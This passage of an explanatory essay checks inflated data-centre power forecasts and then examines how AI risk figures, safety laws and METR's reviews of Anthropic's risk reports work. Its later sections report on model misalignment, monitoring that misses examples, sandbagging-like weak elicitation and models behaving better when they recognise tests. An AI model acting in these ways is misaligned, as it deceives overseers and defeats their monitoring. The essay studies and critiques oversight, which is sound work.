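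ClickZ muddled the correction by comparing the 8 percent with a Berkeley estimate of 3 percent. The Berkeley figure covered all office, telephone and network equipment, so it should have been compared with Mills's 13 percent. By 2010 data centres used about 2 percent of US electricity, according to Trellis.

This history is a reason to check today's forecasts, but they could still be right. PNNL, another government laboratory, reports that data centres' electricity use was fairly stable until 2017, because better equipment offset the growth in computing, and then rose quickly as AI servers arrived. Data centres' share of US electricity rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent in 2023. The research institute EPRI, which repeated the 13 percent figure in 2000, now expects that share to reach 9 to 17 percent by 2030 (*Powering Intelligence 2026*, 2026).

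### Counting data centres that nobody has built

Planners measure a data centre by the power it can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about a fifth of New York City's average power use. A developer who wants to build asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility uses such requests in its forecast of demand. Regional grid operators combine the utilities' forecasts to decide how many power plants and lines the region needs.

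In Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*, a data-centre company says it often negotiates with several power providers at once to see which can connect it first. Suppose a developer wants one data centre of 0.2 GW and applies to five utilities. Together, the utilities count 1 GW of requests. If each assumes a 20 percent chance of getting the project, their forecasts add up to the correct 0.2 GW. If each assumes 50 percent, which may seem cautious to a planner who sees only one application, the total is 0.5 GW, two and a half times the real demand.

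Utilities also have little reason to be sceptical. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains that regulators let many utilities earn a return on what they build, and that other customers pay if the new load never arrives. PJM, the largest US grid operator, also uses forecasts when it sets the terms of the auctions that pay power plants to be available. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter from the state's advocate for electricity customers, warns PJM that inflated requests could cost those customers billions of dollars.

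In the broadest estimate of the overcount, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie finds that utilities and grid operators will probably commit to only 28 percent of the 1,066 GW that developers are requesting, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). Industry growth forecasts imply that the whole country's peak demand is about 830 GW. CoStar News' *Power system development seen lagging far behind data center project demand* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to slow permits and late equipment, which can stop a project that has real customers, so the other 72 percent is not all duplicate requests.

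Estimates of the share of proposed projects that are credible vary by region. Exelon, a utility in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, considers 22 percent of its 65 GW of possible projects likely (Power Magazine, *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*). Techstrong IT cites reports that about half of the applications in PJM's region are credible, and far fewer in Texas. Texas received 198 GW of new applications from large users in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clean Power Press (2026). That is almost 15 times the 13.5 GW that S&P Global (2026) expects the state's data centres to need this year. James Burke, the head of the power company Vistra, blamed speculation by developers for the overstated queues, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra sells electricity, so it would seem to benefit when people expect high demand,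 but it already owns power plants and may also want to discourage rivals from building more.

Forecasts are much less inflated than the queues of requests behind them, because planners discount the requests. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) added up the utilities' forecasts and got about 90 GW of new data-centre demand by 2030. Market analysts expected little more than 65 GW, and by that estimate the utilities' total is about 40 percent too high. PJM has since told utilities to throw out duplicate requests. In January 2026 it cut its forecast of peak demand for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW (Bloomberg, *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*, 2026). The cut followed a closer look at which projects were likely to need power, according to *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr,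 2026).

Deposits make duplicate applications expensive. If every utility required a $20 million deposit and kept it when a developer withdrew, withdrawing four duplicate applications would cost the developer $80 million. Firm contracts also make the developer pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it, so other customers don't have to cover the cost of an idle line. Utilities in eight of the ten largest data-centre areas have changed their pricing terms, according to the Large Public Power Council's *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*. S&P Global reports that requests have fallen at some utilities, and gives Ohio Power as an example. A deposit shows that a developer is serious, but the developer may still misjudge how many customers it will have.

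### Checking the forecasts against the supply of chips

AI data centres need chips that only a few companies make, so chip supply limits how much electricity they can use. In July 2025, London Economics International used this limit to check forecasts of US data centre demand. It added up regional forecasts covering 77 percent of the US power market and calculated how many AI chips would use that much electricity. The total was 90 percent of the additional chips projected to be produced worldwide through 2030 (London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025)). The United States accounted for less than half of chip demand. If it got half of the new chips, only about 56 percent of the forecast load could be reached (50 ÷ 90).

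An environmental law group paid for this study, and such groups often oppose the gas plants and pipelines that high forecasts help utilities justify. The check can be redone with newer data from Epoch AI, which estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. If half of all new chips go to the United States and all new data-centre load comes from AI, then adding L gigawatts of American load by the end of 2030 would require the power demand of the world's AI chips to grow from 30 GW to 30 + 2L GW.

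| New US load | World total needed | Growth in five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 GW (analysts) | 160 GW | 5-fold | 40% |
| 90 GW (utilities' forecasts) | 210 GW | 7-fold | 48% |
| 303 GW (utilities' firmer commitments) | 636 GW | 21-fold | 84% |
| 1,066 GW (all requests) | 2,162 GW | 72-fold | 135% |

The 303 GW comes from Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). Some of it, like many of the requests, is probably for dates after 2030. The calculation understates the growth needed by leaving out old chips that owners retire, and overstates it by counting ordinary data centres as AI.

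By this check, the utilities' forecast is plausible, since the world's chips would have to double about every 21 months. The full list of requests is not plausible by 2030, because chip supply would have to more than double every year for five years. This test is weaker than Odlyzko's modem calculation, because the result depends on how fast chip makers can build more factories.

The 65 GW benchmark may also be out of date, since it rests on a 2024 projection from chip shipments. Wood Mackenzie now thinks US data-centre capacity may reach 110 GW by 2030, nearly four times the current level, even after allowing for projects that fail (Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*). That would be an increase of roughly 80 GW, close to the 90 GW that looked excessive in 2025.

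### How busy the data centres are

Data centres use much more of their capacity than the fibre networks of 2002, which were almost empty. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* cites BloombergNEF's estimates that the world's data centres had 84 GW of capacity in 2025 and used 500 billion kilowatt-hours. At full capacity all year, they would have used 736 billion, so they ran at about 68 percent. The true share was probably a little higher, because some of that capacity opened during the year. *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* puts the share lower, at 59 percent, and forecasts a rise to 69 percent.

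Wilson and colleagues report that large data centres served by the utility Dominion in Virginia had a load factor of 82 percent in 2024. Load factor is average use divided by peak use, so it doesn't measure how much of the requested capacity is used. A data centre that steadily draws half the power it requested has a load factor of 100 percent.

These figures make a glut as large as the one in fibre unlikely so far, but they cover all data centres, and Wilson and colleagues found no public utility forecast that tracked AI separately. Electricity use also doesn't show who is paying for it. A company training its next model uses as much power as one serving customers, but its investors may be paying for that power.

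Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence that sales can cover the cost of computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Revenue was therefore almost seven times the cost of serving customers and about 1.35 times the two costs together. Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, a ratio that presumably leaves out some of the research spending. The company still did not make an overall profit in the third quarter, and the results of one fast-growing company are little guide to those of its weaker competitors.

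The owner of a data centre also needs strong demand to last longer than half a year. Dark fibre can go unused for years before customers need it, but AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so whoever bought them needs tenants to keep paying for most of the chips' useful life.

### What long-term commitments show

Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including deals to lease chips. It owes much of this money no matter how much its customers use. A later version of its prospectus disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments. The $475 billion is nearly 20 times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its first-half pace.

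Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Most of them pay only for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, or about $1 for every $44 it had promised its suppliers. It has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

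A commitment like this is much better evidence than a grid request, because breaking it is expensive. But it is evidence of what Anthropic expects, and WorldCom also signed long leases because it expected rapid growth. A cloud company can count Anthropic's promise as future sales and ask a utility for power to fulfil it, and the utility can add the request to its forecast. An investor might then see three signs of strong demand that all depend on Anthropic's customers buying much more than they have agreed to buy.

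Anthropic's customers could still do so, since its revenue grew far faster than its cost of serving them in the first half of the year. If they don't, Anthropic, the suppliers it can't pay, or both could bear the loss. The suppliers could rent the machines to someone else, though probably at a lower price if many AI companies cut back at the same time.

### Shortage now and glut later

*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) presents the case for a shortage with figures from the insurance broker Howden, which show data centres' power demand growing 19 percent a year and the grid 2 percent. These rates apply to very different amounts. If data centres use 4.5 percent of US electricity, 19 percent growth adds about 0.9 percent of the national total in a year, less than half of what 2 percent growth in the grid adds. If both rates held, the yearly increase in data centres' demand would take five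 or six years to exceed the grid's.

Supply is tighter in some regions. PJM has 78 GW of committed data-centre load but only 36 GW of dependable new generation on the way, according to ECD Online's *Is data centre development outpacing the grid?*. The new plants could serve 46 percent of that load, so even if half of it never appeared, PJM would have little to spare for other growth or for replacing old plants. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, accepts that developers routinely file duplicate interconnection requests but thinks real demand exceeds what the grid can handle (Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026)).

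National electricity statistics helped to refute Mills, but they can't settle whether the demand now forecast is real. The utilities' forecasts imply that electricity use will grow 5.7 percent a year to 2030, while the EIA expects generation to grow only 2.7 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026)). Growth would be slow if the demand were imaginary, but also if it were real and developers couldn't get connected. Some developers also face political opposition. According to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026), an estimated 191 GW of planned capacity was newly at risk after the November elections.

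A shortage today also doesn't rule out a glut later. Carriers responded to the congestion of 1996 by building new lines just as traffic growth was slowing. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so utilities that order them now must rely on forecasts of what AI companies' customers will want in the 2030s. Few of those customers have signed contracts that run that long.

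## How these figures enter AI risk assessments and how they can be audited

If a utility overestimates demand, its customers may pay for power lines they don't need. AI companies and governments use the same kinds of figures to decide how dangerous a model is, what safeguards it needs and which companies a safety law covers. In these decisions, an underestimate can do as much harm as an overestimate.

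### From figures to decisions

Capability scores matter most in developers' *safety frameworks*, policies that state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A framework sets thresholds, such as the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon, and the developer decides whether a model has crossed them. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a framework. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires them to define thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them choose the thresholds.

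A test can much more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged, based partly on information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. As outside evaluators' tests become too easy to find a model's limits, the evaluators have to rely more on the developer's own figures.

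The developer also decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

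Estimates of how much AI speeds up research feed into forecasts. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be 2.1 years away at 1.9 times that pace, and 2.9 years away at 1.4 times. Some forecasters also expect the pace to keep rising. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd may be right, but he assumes, as the telecom carriers did, that a recent trend will continue.

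Revenue determines which companies have the heaviest duties under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety disclosures. These duties apply to a developer of the largest models if the developer and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues in excess of $500 million" in the previous calendar year (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

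Both laws therefore count gross revenue, but New York's definitions don't explain what "gross" means. Suppose customers pay cloud companies $600 million for a developer's models, and the cloud companies keep 20 percent. If the developer records these sales gross, it is over the $500 million threshold. If it records them net, at $480 million, it might argue that it is under. The ambiguity doesn't affect Anthropic or OpenAI, which are far above the threshold, but it could matter to a smaller developer.

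Using the previous calendar year's revenue also delays coverage. Anthropic recognised $386 million in revenue in 2024, so the company would have been below the threshold throughout 2025 had the laws applied then, even though its run rate had reached $4 billion by July that year. A threshold based on run rate would have captured this growth sooner, but it would have relied on a figure that no auditor checks.

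New York originally planned to use a different measure, more than $100 million spent on computing to train large models, according to Mondaq. That is arguably closer to the danger, since a company can train a powerful model before it has any customers. New York bans all developers of the largest models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. California at least requires a state department to advise the legislature every year on whether to update its definitions, according to Goodwin (2025).

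The European Union's AI Act uses a count of business users to help decide which general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the European market, which the act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This counts access, so a business that signed up and never came back could still be included. A firm with 500 employee accounts might count as one business user or as 500. The definition hardly matters for ChatGPT, which had 9 million paying business users worldwide in February 2026, but it could determine whether a newer product reaches 10,000.

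### When a company gains from a low figure

A *risk report* is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are and how well it contains the danger. Here developers can have an incentive to understate rather than exaggerate, as with Google's two statements about its research, because the strengths that attract investors can also lead to more safeguards, a delayed release or attention from regulators. Anthropic faced both incentives when it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, between two METR reviews of whether its models were still too limited to cause a catastrophe.

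A developer can get a low score on a danger test without lying, by making less effort to draw out what the model can do. A test that allows only one attempt will usually miss an ability that the model shows only occasionally. A company might try much harder to get high scores for a launch announcement than for a danger test. Readers can check for this by comparing the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time behind the two sets of scores.

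Anthropic has also published figures that made its risk look higher. Mowshowitz reports that the safety document for its Opus 5.5 model estimated a research speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Such an admission is better evidence than a reassurance, because the company had a reason not to make it. But a warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its power, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the admission is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier.

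### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one that was slightly more capable than Mythos 5. A long section covers *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

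METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

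Their agreement should therefore reassure people much less than the word "low" suggests. If the main protection is that a model is not yet capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens as models improve. The whole case then also depends on capability scores, which a developer might underestimate.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a list of what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. Even so, a careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring.

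METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers another part of the same report, about the danger that AI could automate research. METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic meant as an early warning. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing separately, went further, concluding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Risk can still be low when an early-warning threshold is crossed, because the warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a company that misses the warning loses the time it was meant to provide.

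METR had criticized Anthropic's February report more sharply. The report argued, partly from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small mistake that matters more in a small survey. METR's own trial with programmers had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

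METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the February report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument was poor. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would not know that METR found the report's own evidence unpersuasive.

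Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. If a model can tell it is being tested, repeating the same kind of test a hundred more times makes the figure more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### How this differs from a financial audit

Reviewers of AI risk mostly work under arrangements that the developer accepted voluntarily, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. This difference affects how far the reviewers' approval can be trusted.

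| | Audit of a public company's accounts | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Standard-setting bodies write the accounting rules | Anthropic writes its own thresholds and can change them |
| Access | The auditor can refuse to approve accounts if the company withholds records | METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show |
| Independence | The company pays the auditor, but rules limit financial and family ties | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of the models, and no audit law limits its ties |
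| Liability | Investors can sue over false accounts | States can fine some false statements about risk |
| Publication | The company must publish the auditor's opinion with its annual accounts | Anthropic can remove material and, under some agreements, veto the review |

The contents page of Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. When a company changes a threshold between reports, readers can't tell whether the risk has changed unless someone also applies the old threshold to the new models. The company may still have good reasons for the revision, since early definitions often turn out to be vague.

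METR's access has varied widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions. A year later, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report, while METR staff assessing Anthropic's research had access to company data for eleven weeks. Every access agreement should let reviewers say which conclusions relied on redacted evidence, as METR could in the eleven-week assessment, so that readers know when the public evidence is incomplete.

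A veto is more dangerous than a redaction because it can hide an entire review. If a developer commissioned five reviews and blocked the two critical ones, the public would see only the three favorable ones. This is the same selection problem as testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review, and it let a critical one appear six days before its prospectus. An agreement that lets the evaluator announce every review it starts would allow the public to check whether any went unpublished.

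The penalties are also much weaker than in finance. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it gives private citizens no right to sue. A false revenue figure in the prospectus could cost Anthropic far more than a false statement about catastrophic risk.

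Risk estimates are harder to check than revenue, even with equally strict audits. An auditor could check Anthropic's run-rate claims against its accounts within months. But if a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the true chance is 5 percent, a year will probably pass without one at either rate. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only weak support for the low estimate, and reviewers have to judge the evidence and reasoning behind it before a catastrophe happens.

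Financial audits don't guarantee the truth either. Arthur Andersen approved WorldCom's accounts before investors learned they were false. WorldCom paid Andersen, whereas METR isn't paid by the companies it evaluates. AI evaluators most lack the right to see a company's evidence and to publish conclusions it dislikes.

### Audit laws and evaluators inside companies

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires them every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's bill included yearly independent audits before it passed, according to a summary on LegiPlex, but the final law does not require them. New York's RAISE Act included audit obligations when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*.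 The amended text instead requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors and report how far those assessors were involved.

Large developers must send a New York state office a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The public won't see these summaries because the state's public-records law does not apply to them, and a weakness is that the developers write them themselves. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove. They must also keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was honest.

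In September 2026 Amodei proposed instead that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

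Evaluators inside a company could see an unreleased model's scores before anyone chose which to publish, and notice if staff tested less thoroughly for dangers than for marketing. A short test would miss both. But the comparison with bank supervisors makes the plan look stronger than it is. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic could ask METR to leave.

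Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It also accepts free use of models that the companies otherwise sell. Gyges traces part of METR's funding, through a $10 million grant from a RAND programme, to donors who have invested in Anthropic, but admits there is no proof that the donors meant the money for METR. METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it can resist such pressure, but we can't tell from it what METR might have written without those ties. A formal check for conflicts of interest would take little effort relative to the doubt it could remove.

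Those ties exist partly because expertise is scarce. In September, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Someone who has worked on a company's safety team knows where to look for problems, but may also have friends there or have helped write the methods under review. Accounting firms face the same difficulty and keep new recruits off audits of periods when those recruits worked for the client. METR could do the same, though with about 35 employees it has fewer people to choose from.

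Cost is a weaker objection. The assessment of Anthropic's research took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Repeating it at four companies every quarter would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or nine or ten people. That would be a large share of METR's staff but a trivial expense for the companies. Continuously supervising everything the companies do would take many more people, and a public body would probably have to raise salaries to recruit them.

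Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's research assessment to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of what made one laboratory faster could speed up the others, which would make the risk worse. But the same concern can justify hiding almost anything. A second evaluator or a government office could see the full evidence in confidence and publish only whether it agrees. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it removed.

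Some assessments can be published with little kept secret. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Assessing several companies at once also makes it harder for any of them to refuse on the grounds that openness would help its rivals, since all of them would disclose the same things.

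### Checking one claim from start to finish

Outsiders can check a claim before laws or better access arrive. The methods that exposed the traffic figure and tested later AI claims fit into a short procedure:

1. Restate the claim with its unit, population and period.
2. Find the original source, and count all repetitions of it as one piece of evidence.
3. Work out what else would have to be true, and compare that with a known limit, as Odlyzko did with modem speeds.
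4. Look for data from someone who would gain from the opposite answer.
5. Measure the quantity again, or change the method and see how much the answer moves.
6. Publish a range, along with what would change it.

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models "twice as fast" is a good test case because it is recent, already affects forecasts and comes from a careful source. The finding compares two growth rates. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. "Twice as fast" could easily be misread to mean that researchers do twice as much work or that the models are twice as capable. The claim covers one company, about a year of progress, and tasks with clear measures of success.

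The finding appears in many places, including EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Mowshowitz's commentary, but they all rely on METR's report, which analyzed scores from Anthropic. Anthropic's statements that research is accelerating are not fully independent confirmation either, because they may draw on the same internal data.

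No physical limit rules out capability growing at 1.9 times the old rate. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without the additional help from AI, growth would then have been about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI would have made it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If capability growth rises in proportion to research speed and coding takes 40 percent of researchers' time, AI would have to make coding about 19 times as fast to produce this effect through coding alone. If coding takes 60 percent, 2.7 times would be enough. The guess is therefore possible, but it probably requires AI to help with more than coding.

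Few sources have an interest in showing that Anthropic's models are improving slowly. Anthropic itself has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one, so its data could be biased in either direction. METR warns about AI dangers and might get more attention and donations from an alarming result. But according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October, but that is weak evidence about Anthropic. The best additional source would be a rival that tested Anthropic's old and new models itself and had a reason to show that they were improving slowly.

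The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that its statistical interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Early scores that were recorded too low could greatly exaggerate an acceleration. Suppose the index rose one point a month for the 19 months up to October 2025, then 1.9 points a month for a year. If the true level in October 2025 was four points higher than recorded, growth was about 1.21 points a month before that date and 1.57 after it, so it sped up by a factor of about 1.3 rather than 1.9. An outside tester could check this by running models from before and after October 2025 on the same private tasks with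 the same tools and computing time.

The public can do only part of that test because it can't run Anthropic's internal models or see the redacted evidence. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

A fair version of the claim would be that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a best estimate of 1.9 from its own models and 1.4 when other developers are included. AI probably caused much of the increase, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. At 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, the milestone that was four years away would arrive in anywhere from about 17 months to more than three and a half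 years.
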